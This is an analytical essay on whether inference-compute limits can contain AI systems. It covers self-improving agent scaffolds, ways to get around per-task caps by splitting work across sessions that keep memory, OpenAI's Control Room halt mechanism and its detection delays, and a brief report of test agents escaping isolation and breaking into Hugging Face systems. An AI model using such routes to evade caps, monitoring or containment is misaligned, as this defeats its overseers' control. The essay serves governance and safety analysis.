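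| Model | Benchmark | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | DeepSWE | 68.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | DeepSWE | 76.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | DeepSWE | 83.0 | 85.7 |

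The gains in the upper half of the table are large, and they don't come only from fitting one test. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench also raised the score from 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages that the search had never used. But the comparison does not hold the inference budget fixed. The agent's changes to itself included trying each task several times and having a model pick the best attempt, which takes more tokens per task. Part of the rise from 20% to 50% is therefore ordinary inference scaling, which a token cap would limit.

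Zhang and colleagues also started with a very basic scaffold on purpose, so that improvements would be easy to see. The best evolved agent did about as well as the best open-source agent that people had designed for the benchmark, but worse than the leading commercial ones. So the system mostly caught up with existing engineering, and a system that started with a good scaffold would probably have gained less.

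For Astra, the new scaffold at low effort did about as well as the old one at high effort, as we would expect if it increased the effective budget. But at high effort, the new scaffold gained only 2.7 points, which is less than one of the test's 28 tasks. It seems to have brought Astra to its existing plateau at a lower effort level without raising the plateau much. Effort levels don't cap tokens, so the new scaffold may also use more tokens at each level.

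These searches are expensive. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which describes a similar system whose agents share what they learn, puts a run of either method at about $13,000, nearly all of it for testing the new agents. The best Astra scaffold took 587 million tokens to find, with each output token counted as five because it costs five times as much. At $10 per million input tokens, that is about $5,900. The unweighted count would be lower, but the search would probably still not fit into a single session capped at 50 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's time-horizon estimates. It could fit into a series of such sessions if each one could read the archive left by the last.

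*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a version that uses less compute: Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task and so needs no separate search beforehand. In all these cases, researchers set the system up to modify itself and gave it tests to measure its progress. These cases don't show that a deployed agent would start such a project on its own, although an agent that can edit its own scaffold and run tests has most of what it would need.

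### Speeding up the code it runs on

AI systems also write faster versions of the software that runs AI models. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and starts the next round from the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one important kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on the chip, in this case multiplying large matrices.

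The gap between those two numbers follows from Amdahl's law. A 23% speed-up cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so if total time fell by 1%, the kernel took up only about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved at most that 5%. Google Cloud also reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. That is a lot of hardware for Google, but a single system with 0.7% more computation to spend on each task would extend its time horizon by less than half a percent.

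*KernelEvolve* (2025) reports larger speed-ups at Meta, where an agent took hours, instead of the weeks an expert would need, to write kernels that ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as standard versions. These figures are also for individual parts of a larger program. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), which describes an agent that wrote a replacement for a widely used attention kernel, warns that speed-ups measured on only a few input sizes tend to shrink in production.

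Google and Meta use these results in real products, but engineers chose the targets and decided what to install. To speed itself up, a contained system would need to change the software that serves it, which its operator can keep out of reach. Faster code also helps only under some kinds of limit. A model that runs twice as fast can do twice as much in a fixed time, and its horizon would grow about 1.6 times. If the limit is on tokens, the model would finish sooner but could do no more work.

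### Updating the weights during use

None of the methods so far change the model's parameters. A system that can also train itself may be able to do things that its original parameters would not allow at any budget.

The mildest form is test-time training, in which a temporary copy of the model trains on the material it is given for a task. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, with ten solved examples of each task in the prompt. Briefly training on those examples before answering raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%. The system can discard the changes after the task, so the improvement need not last.

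*TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can also learn from problems without being given the answers. The model answers each problem many times, and training rewards the attempts that gave the most common answer. On the 2024 AIME, this raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2%, using only the exam questions. Part of the gain comes from training the model to give in one attempt the answer it previously reached by majority vote over many. Like voting, the method fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat that answer.

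*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The model is given a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and is trained on those notes. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly when trained on the passage alone, and 47.0% when trained on its own notes after learning which kinds worked best. To teach it this, the researchers needed questions with known answers, and they had to train and test a copy of the model on each candidate set of notes, which took 30 to 45 seconds per set.

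AlphaProof's training on variants of a problem is the clearest example of weight updates solving problems that more search did not. However, this training took far too much computation to fit a budget set for ordinary search.

Researchers designed all of these systems to learn this way, but in ordinary deployment, weights mostly stay fixed. Goemans and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. They warn that if developers solve this problem, a model could become more capable or lose some of its safety training after testing. Training does leave an obvious trace, because it changes the parameters the developer tested.

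### Do the gains build on one another?

A single efficiency improvement is limited, and an operator could allow for it with a safety margin. Planning would be much harder if each improvement the system made helped it find the next.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Let R be all the work the system has done on improving itself, measured in effective tokens, and suppose its efficiency grows as R^r. In every session, it spends the same number of tokens on this work, but those tokens are worth more as its efficiency rises. If r is less than 1, efficiency after t sessions grows roughly as

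t^(r/(1 − r)).

Ten times as many sessions make the system about 1.8 times as efficient if r = 0.2, and ten times as efficient if r = 0.5. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and above 1 it grows even faster until some other limit stops it. This growth requires memory across sessions. If the operator wipes the system after each session, R returns to its starting value, and the system can never become more efficient than one session's work can make it.

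None of the experiments above measured r, but some offer evidence on whether gains build on each other. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent also does the next round of editing, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. Improvements can also remain useful when the model is replaced, since the scaffold evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more. Goemans and colleagues point out that once someone knows how to build a good scaffold, the knowledge spreads freely.

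Memory strengthens the case for compounding. A system capped at 50 million tokens per session can't finish a job that takes 200 million tokens in one session. It can finish in five if it uses a tenth of each session's budget to read and write notes, provided the notes preserve everything that matters. Later sessions can also use the tools, skills and scaffolds from all the earlier ones. The cap still limits what the system can do in one session, but what it can do over a year depends on how many sessions it has and what it is allowed to keep between them.

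However, gains usually shrink as a search goes on. *Group-Evolving Agents* lists the changes that led to its best agent on SWE-bench. The first four raised the score by a total of 52 points, and the last three, all to the editing tools, raised it by 8. In the study by Iacob and colleagues, the same kind of search without the evolving reviewer found its best programming agent after 429 million tokens and did not improve on it afterward. The reviewer allowed the search to continue, but the final difference between the two searches was two tasks out of 28.

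Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, make the most careful argument for a limit. They had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku repeatedly revise their fixes for 55 software bugs. For Sonnet, the three rounds of revision raised the average share of tests passed by 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 percentage points. They prove that gains must shrink towards zero whenever quality has a fixed maximum, and assume that a frozen model has such a maximum, whatever scaffold it builds. Running more copies would not overcome this limit, because choosing the best of several agents' answers does no better than the best agent, and a majority vote fails if the agents make the same mistakes. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the 30 agents based on the two Claude models failed.

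The proof is sound but establishes less than it might seem to, because any score capped at 100% has to level off, whereas a time horizon has no maximum. The measured decline is also ambiguous, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge, because the bugs still unsolved after each round are the harder ones. They found a similar decline in 401 real AI-assisted programming sessions, where the amount of changed code tended to fall from one saved change to the next. But it fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so the decline may simply reflect how people and machines edit code.

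The assumption that models are frozen is plausible for a system under a tight cap, but it does not always hold. A system with enough computation could train a new model without changing its own weights. A budget of millions of tokens is too small to train a leading model, but adjusting an existing one takes far less computation, as the s1 experiment showed.

Even if the weights set a ceiling, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues stress that the system may approach it unevenly. A new tool can suddenly make a whole group of tasks possible. Their example is an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and can then check fixes it couldn't check before. An operator who has seen gains shrink for several rounds can't rule out such a jump.

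The level at which capability plateaus matters more for a bound than how quickly the system reaches it. Greater efficiency shifts the capability curve to the left without raising its plateau, so if the plateau is below the dangerous level, efficiency gains the system makes itself are harmless. But if the cap is the only thing keeping the system below that level, every efficiency gain reduces the safety margin. In the example at the start of this section, a fourfold gain would have the same effect as an operator raising the cap from 2.5 to 10 million tokens.

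Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would help settle this question. It would give one frozen model four successively richer scaffolds: no tools, then the ability to run tests, then code search as well, and finally the ability to write tools and keep them for later rounds. Every scaffold would face the same tasks for the same number of rounds. If scaffolds only help the model reach its limits sooner, coverage with many attempts would level off at the same height for all four. If a model can extend its own limits, the plateau would be higher for the richer scaffolds, and with the last one it might keep rising during the run.

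## What would a limit on inference have to count?

Anyone who caps a system's inference has to choose a unit, such as tokens, FLOP, dollars, hours or running copies. They also have to decide whether the cap applies to each call, each task, each user or a whole data centre.

### What each unit misses

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on the same 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The table shows the results when the agents could search the web, with costs at list prices.

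| Model | Problems solved | All tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 | 0.9 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 | 7.2 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 | 5.8 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 1,026 | 23.0 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 972 | 9.7 | $312 |

The DeepSeek model processed 27 times as many tokens as Astra but cost a third as much. A cap averaging one million tokens per problem would not have affected Astra but would have restricted the other four models, all of which solved fewer problems.

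The choice of which tokens to count also matters. About 90% of Astra's tokens were cached input, text that the provider had recently processed and stored for reuse. Gemini used almost three times as many total tokens as Opus but generated fewer output tokens, so a cap on all tokens would restrict Gemini more, while a cap on output tokens would restrict Opus more.

A FLOP count accounts for large models doing more arithmetic per token than small ones, but outsiders usually can't calculate it for closed models because developers don't publish the number of active parameters. The count also leaves out the work of moving data, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and communication between chips. The index assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens of cached context and adds only about 1,000 new ones,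 according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on Epoch AI's estimates. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 50% of the world's peak arithmetic capacity but, on this index, about 73% of its capacity to run agents. Blackwell chips could therefore run about 2.7 times as many agents as other chips with the same rated FLOP.

Money is easy to count, but the price of the same computation depends on the contract. Chandra and colleagues ran GLM on a subscription, which cost them $180 for two rounds of the test. The same tokens would have cost $683 at list prices. A developer that runs its own model pays only for hardware and electricity.

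A time limit doesn't measure how much computation happens per hour. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and GPT-6.1 Sol both averaged about 1.8 hours per task, but the Astra runs cost $26.91 each and the Sol runs $5.33. A time limit also doesn't account for parallel copies. A thousand agents that each stop after eight hours have done a total of 333 days of work.

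A limit on the number of copies would not account for how long each copy runs, which could be a minute or a month. It would also count a copy of a cheap model the same as a copy of an expensive one. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones.

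A token cap doesn't count computation by the agent's own programs, and the other counts normally don't either. For example, one of the physics problems asks for the flow of a fluid over a flat plate, and the expected solution is a three-dimensional numerical simulation, which runs on an ordinary processor.

Adding the tools' FLOP to the total would hardly help, because a program can do a great deal of useful arithmetic with the FLOP a model uses to produce one token. Kimi K3 uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which would take a processor core 20 seconds at ten billion operations a second. An operator who worries about what tools can do has to limit them separately. Chandra and colleagues in effect did this by giving each task two virtual processors and four gigabytes of memory, though they set no limit on tokens or cost.

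### From one call to a whole data centre

The smallest unit a limit could count is a single call to the model, and providers already cap the output of each call. Such a cap can keep a model from finishing a task. On one physics problem, Opus kept hitting its output limit and never gave a valid answer, although it solved the same problem in the run without web access. But agents can spread their work over many calls. Astra averaged 108 steps per task in *FrontierPhysics*. If each step is one call and Astra can output up to 128,000 tokens per call, a task could still produce almost 14 million tokens.

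A cap per task has to allow for unusually long tasks. Astra's median cost per task in *FrontierPhysics* was $15.24, but one task in twenty cost more than $90.77. An operator who wants 95% of such tasks to finish has to set the cap at about six times the median cost.

Users can also get around a per-task cap by splitting up their work. Suppose a provider allows $10 per task, and a project would cost $20,000 in a single run. The user splits it into $10 sessions, using $2 of each to read the output of earlier sessions and $8 for new work. The project then takes 2,500 sessions and costs $25,000. If each session lasts two hours and 100 run at a time, it finishes in 50 hours. The cap raises the price by a quarter but doesn't prevent the project. A state with the $10 million that Noam Brown imagines could buy a million such sessions.

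This requires a project that divides into pieces costing $8 or less, and a way to keep the results of each session. If the provider deletes everything after each session and the user can't save it elsewhere, each of the 2,500 sessions is a separate attempt to do the whole project for $10.

Some problems may also be hard to divide into parts. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that parallel agents mostly make work faster, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Naam acknowledges that there is little experimental data so far. If the pattern holds, a per-task cap would restrict work on a single hard problem much more than work on a large project with many separate parts.

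A cap per user covers all of a person's tasks, but only if the provider can tell who the person is. Someone with 50 accounts gets 50 times the limit, and a provider can't see what its customers buy from competitors. A cap on a whole data centre covers everything that runs there, however users divide their work, but it can't single out a dangerous project. If a million customers each spend $1 a day, one more customer who spends $10,000 a day adds only 1% to the total.

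### How a fixed limit loosens

A limit that is tight today can be loose in a year, because new models reach the same scores for less money. Ruiloba Portilla estimated how quickly this happens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, calculating the cost of running the index on each model as the number of output tokens it used multiplied by their price. For each of several scores, Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model that had reached it and fitted an exponential trend. In the median trend, the cost fell 73-fold per year.

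If costs fall by a factor of g each year, a fixed limit of B dollars will after t years buy results that would have cost

B × g^t

at the start. With g = 73, a $10 limit buys $85 worth of results after six months and $730 worth after a year. It doubles in effect about every two months. To keep it equally tight, the operator would have to lower it to 14 cents after one year.

Other estimates of g are much lower. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used three in science, mathematics and programming. The table shows what a $10 limit would be worth if each rate stayed constant.

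| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Worth after one year | Worth after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | $50–100 | $250–1,000 |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | $130 | $1,690 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 73-fold | $730 | $53,290 |

The highest figure is also the least stable. Ruiloba Portilla got 32,000-fold a year when giving more weight to the trends that fitted best, but only 27-fold after leaving out one score level, where the very expensive o1 distorted the trend.

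Part of the disagreement may come from how recently models first reached each score. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new, close to Ruiloba Portilla's median of 73, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows evenly in between, the cost falls about 350-fold over the two years, compared with 5,329-fold at a constant 73-fold a year. A $10 limit would then allow what had cost about $3,500 two years earlier. The fast early rate matters most for a dangerous capability that has only just become possible at great expense.

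A limit in FLOP loosens more slowly than a limit in dollars because cheaper chips don't affect it. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by about 49% a year, so a dollar limit allows about 1.5 times as much arithmetic each year even if nothing else changes. Competition and lower profit margins can loosen a dollar limit further, but they don't change what a fixed number of FLOP can do.

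The remaining factor is progress in the models and the software that runs them. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this progress at about threefold a year. They looked only at openly available models, which should sell for close to their cost because any company can serve them, and then removed the effect of falling hardware prices. At that rate, a limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP would in two years allow what now takes 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The improvement may be faster for the most capable models, since their prices fell fastest in the same study. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

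All these factors apply to a rule that covers whichever model is current. If the limit applies to one model with fixed weights, the arithmetic per token stays much the same. A dollar limit still loosens as chips and prices change. A FLOP limit loosens only if people find better scaffolds or the system learns to use its budget better.

Total inference can grow even if no single task gets more. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first figure compares the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 and has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. A fixed cap per task would not stop this growth, because operators could run 4.6 times as many tasks.

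Epoch AI expects capacity to grow more slowly from now on. On its index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity per chip of the H200, but the next upgrade should bring only about a 2.2-fold increase. These figures are calculated, and in a check with Kimi K3 the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

New chips also allow more inference under a fixed limit on a data centre's electricity. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, with the same model and speed requirements. That is a seller's best case, but even a fraction of that gain would greatly weaken a limit set in megawatts.

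### Demanding work can be cheap

A spending limit can separate harmless from dangerous work only if the dangerous work costs more. The physics calculations are a reason not to assume that it does. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of $2.33 each, and 46 without web access for $1.90 each.

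The total bill of $116.28 also limits how much individual problems can have cost. At most 11 can have cost more than $10, and at most one more than $100, so a cap of $100 per problem would have left Astra's result almost unchanged. Opus and GLM both cost more at list prices and solved fewer problems, so higher spending did not go with greater ability.

Chandra and colleagues chose problems that apply known methods to new cases, so we can't infer the cost of original research from their result. The broader tasks in *FrontierPhysics* cost Astra about twelve times as much on average, but 95% of them cost less than $91 each.

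Some dangerous work costs more, but not enough to make a spending limit easy to set. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, enough for two such attacks. A daily cap low enough to prevent even one attack would stop that researcher less than halfway through a usual day's work. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the same attack will cost about $77 next year.

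### Who can enforce a limit

A company that sells access to a model can count every token it serves. It can cap calls, tasks and accounts, and refuse further requests once a customer reaches the limit. But it can't count the computation that the customer's own programs do.

A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many each customer has and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum FLOP the customer could have used. It usually can't tell which model the customer runs or what the tokens are for. It could therefore enforce a limit on total computation, but not one on each task.

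A laboratory has the most control over its own staff's use of inference, because it owns both the models and the machines. In August 2026, OpenAI paused inference with its leading models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed individual jobs before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A fixed budget for staff would need frequent revision. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, so a cap set at twice current use would begin to restrict them within weeks.

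OpenAI has since built a central way to halt its research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how the system, called Control Room, works:

1. A researcher's job asks Control Room for an ID.
2. The job sends this ID with every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If someone has halted the job, the engine refuses the request.

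A halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engine briefly stores recent permissions instead of rechecking them each time. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the rest of a halted job may keep running without model output. A simulation that an agent has already started could therefore continue on ordinary processors.

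The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to halt the job. OpenAI's monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to check whether it is a false alarm. A thousand agents each writing 100 tokens a second would write 3.5 million tokens in 35 seconds but 360 million in an hour, so faster detection would save far more computation than a faster switch.

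Monitoring also uses computation, an estimated 20% on top of the inference it covers. On a fixed set of chips, that leaves about 83% of the computation for the inference itself, so a data-centre limit has to specify whether monitoring counts towards it.

Control Room's permission check could also enforce a budget. The engine would add up the tokens or FLOP for each job ID and refuse requests once the job had used up its budget. OpenAI would then have to stop researchers or agents from getting new IDs for parts of the same project. Any such limit works only while the agents stay contained. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

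### When anyone can download the model

None of these companies can count the tokens someone uses when they run a downloaded model on their own machines. Anyone can download Kimi K3, for example, but as Mint points out, most people can't use its full capability because they lack the computing power to run it.

At half a byte per parameter, K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory just to hold its 2.8 trillion parameters. That is far more than a home computer has, but a company can rent a server with enough. The server's owner could refuse to rent it or limit how long the company has it. A company that owns the hardware is limited only by the speed of the machines, the cost of electricity and how long it is willing to wait.

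Providers' limits on closed models can still delay access to a capability. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, the best openly available model at hacking, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a provider's cap on a new hacking capability gives defenders about half a year before others can run a comparable model limited only by their hardware.

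## Should containment limit inference as well as training?

Suppose a regulator wants to keep every AI system below a danger level L. Let B\*(M, S) be the smallest inference budget at which model M with scaffold S reaches L, or infinity if the system's capability levels off below L. Let B_min(T) be the lowest B\* across every model that anyone could train with T FLOP or less, combined with every scaffold anyone could obtain. The table shows what has to be true for each kind of limit to work.

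| Policy | Condition |
|---|---|
| Limit training to T | B_min(T) is above the largest budget anyone can afford |
| Limit inference to B per task | B\* is above B for every model and scaffold in use, for as long as the limit stands |
| Limit both | B_min(T) is above B |

A training limit alone suffices only if capability stays below L at every affordable budget. An inference limit alone suffices only if the model and its efficiency don't improve enough to bring B\* below that limit. The condition for both together to suffice is easier to meet, because the training limit keeps B\* high and the inference limit keeps the budget low.

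Suppose the best model that a training limit allows needs $1 million of inference to reach L. The training limit alone fails, because a state could spend $10 million. Adding an inference limit of $10,000 per task would keep the model below L with a hundredfold margin. If the cost of reaching a fixed score falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, that margin would last about 21 months. It should last somewhat longer with training capped, because part of the past fall in cost probably came from models trained with more compute.

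Whether a training limit would be enough depends partly on whether performance plateaus as a model gets more inference compute, which varies by task. Models level off on many questions they must answer from what they know, but most were still improving on hacking and command-line tasks at the largest budgets AISI tested. So nobody has shown that a training limit alone would hold for hacking. The evidence against a lasting inference limit is stronger, because in every published estimate the cost of reaching a fixed score falls at least fivefold a year. An inference limit alone is plausible mainly for one frozen model whose operator also controls its scaffold.

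### Laws that count training compute

The laws discussed here require developers of models whose training compute exceeds a threshold to assess risks, publish safety policies or report incidents, but none of them caps training.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under guidelines from July 2025, developers must count toward this threshold all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including some inference (European Commission, 2025). If a model writes private training data, for example, the developer counts the computation used to generate all the text, including any that is discarded.

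Suppose a model the size of Kimi K3 writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best trillion for training. At 2.08 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, writing all 10 trillion takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. If the data were publicly accessible, the developer would not need to count any of that compute. Developers can also leave out the compute used for evaluations, exploratory research and training a larger "parent" model whose abilities they distil, or transfer, into a smaller one.

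*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) says that the EU threshold does not address inference. That is accurate for inference by customers after release, but not for inference that produces training data. Under the Code of Practice, developers should also consider inference budgets in their evaluations, but only for models that the Act already treats as a systemic risk.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the state's law, uses the same threshold. Developers must count the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. This presumably includes some inference, since a model generates answers during reinforcement learning. The law's definition doesn't mention synthetic data or anything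 a customer does with the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same threshold and list of computations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Earlier versions went further. The December 2025 text covered distilled models if their own computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists another earlier requirement, a duty to describe tests for misuse, including "execution with increased computational resources". This is a rare reference to inference in a law of this kind. An amendment of March 2026 brought the act closer to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. California's law has neither clause.

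| Rule | Training FLOP | Status | Inference that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | During training, and to make private training data |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked | None mentioned |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | During reinforcement learning |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | From January 2027 | During reinforcement learning |

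None of these thresholds includes the inference that users buy. California could change this, because its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But under the law, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they train or deploy a model, and that outsiders can check. A definition that included inference would do badly on all three, since a developer can't know before release how much its customers will spend on a task.

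### How a model can slip under a training threshold

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times more inference.

We can check this against the measured exchange rates. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes estimating capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference replace one of training, the rate Ruiloba Portilla reports, this amounts to

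equivalent training compute = T × (increase in inference)^(1/1.4).

The formula puts Ord's model at about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to his figure and well above every threshold in the table, so the exchange rate doesn't undermine his example. The weak point is the factor of 10,000, because the formula assumes that the curve never flattens. Ord accepts that current methods often plateau after a few orders of magnitude, but says that companies are finding ways to use much more compute before that happens.

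*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, cites the real case of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can equal a leading one, but weaker evidence that inference was the reason, because o1 also reasons at length. Better training methods could explain the match just as well.

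Even a regulator who wanted to count inference might not notice the uses that matter. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares training thresholds to a law on automatic weapons, which applies to a class of objects. With inference, the danger depends on how someone uses the model, and a single enormous use may add little to the totals. For example, a million times the budget of a typical Kimi K3 task would buy at most 63 billion output tokens, or about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is around a thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Ord doubts that anyone can fix this problem for pre-training thresholds, though he thinks other controls on chips and cloud providers might still work.

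### What tests before release leave out

Piochi calls the problem of models below the threshold "threshold decoupling" and describes two further gaps. "Evaluation staleness" means that tests at a fixed inference budget don't describe a model that later runs with a larger budget. "Reasoning opacity" means that outside auditors often can't see a model's chain of thought, and that the visible text may not reflect what led to the answer.

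Piochi argues that agents make all three gaps worse, since one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, and adds that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. That is possible across all of a model's users, but a single task uses far less compute than training. A run of 50 million K3 tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold.

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. Besides inference, these include better scaffolds and other additions to the system ("systems gain") and access to restricted assets ("asset gain"). A government might combine a model with classified data on software flaws or pathogens that the developer has never seen. The developer can't test that combination at any inference budget, so neither a training limit nor a larger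 test would establish what the government could do. Goemans and colleagues say the size of asset gains is hard to judge, but they cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

### What the critics propose

Ord, Piochi, and Goemans and colleagues all want changes to the rules, but none of them proposes a general cap on inference.

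Ord suggests adding a lower threshold for models that developers have trained to reason at length. A law might cover any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and any model with more than 10²⁴ that has also been trained this way. He acknowledges that this would make the rule less clear-cut, which is what makes thresholds useful. He also proposes capability thresholds, measured with large inference budgets, and more disclosure about the models companies use internally.

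Piochi would have developers do three things, each of which could become a technical annex to the EU's Code of Practice:

- declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call
- test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget available in deployment
- keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request

Because agents make many calls, a declared budget per task or per account would be more informative than one per call. For downloadable models, Piochi asks only for a statement in the model's documentation, since the developer doesn't control the hardware. The reforms also don't cover distillation, which can give a small model more abilities without using more inference.

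Goemans and colleagues propose keeping the rules on models and adding others. Companies that build much more capable systems on top of someone else's model would run their own safety tests. Developers would adopt internal policies requiring extra review before they deploy a model with extended reasoning. After release, they would keep watching public benchmarks for new ways to get more out of the model. Cloud providers might look for unusual spikes in inference. A spike alone would be weak evidence of misuse, but together with an automated warning about dangerous content it could justify inspecting selected records. Because some misuse would still get through, Goemans and colleagues also recommend measures that make attacks harder to carry out or easier to survive, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

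### The case that training limits still work

Ruiloba Portilla concludes from the plateaus and the exchange rate that training thresholds remain viable. If each level of training limits what inference can add, developers still need large training runs to reach the highest capabilities. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the data weaken Ord's example of the 10²⁴ FLOP model but still wants thresholds to allow for some gain from inference. The analysis leaves out repeated sampling, so it may understate the gains on tasks where answers can be checked reliably.

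This research supports a proposal by MIRI for an international agreement that would limit training. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the agreement would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model.

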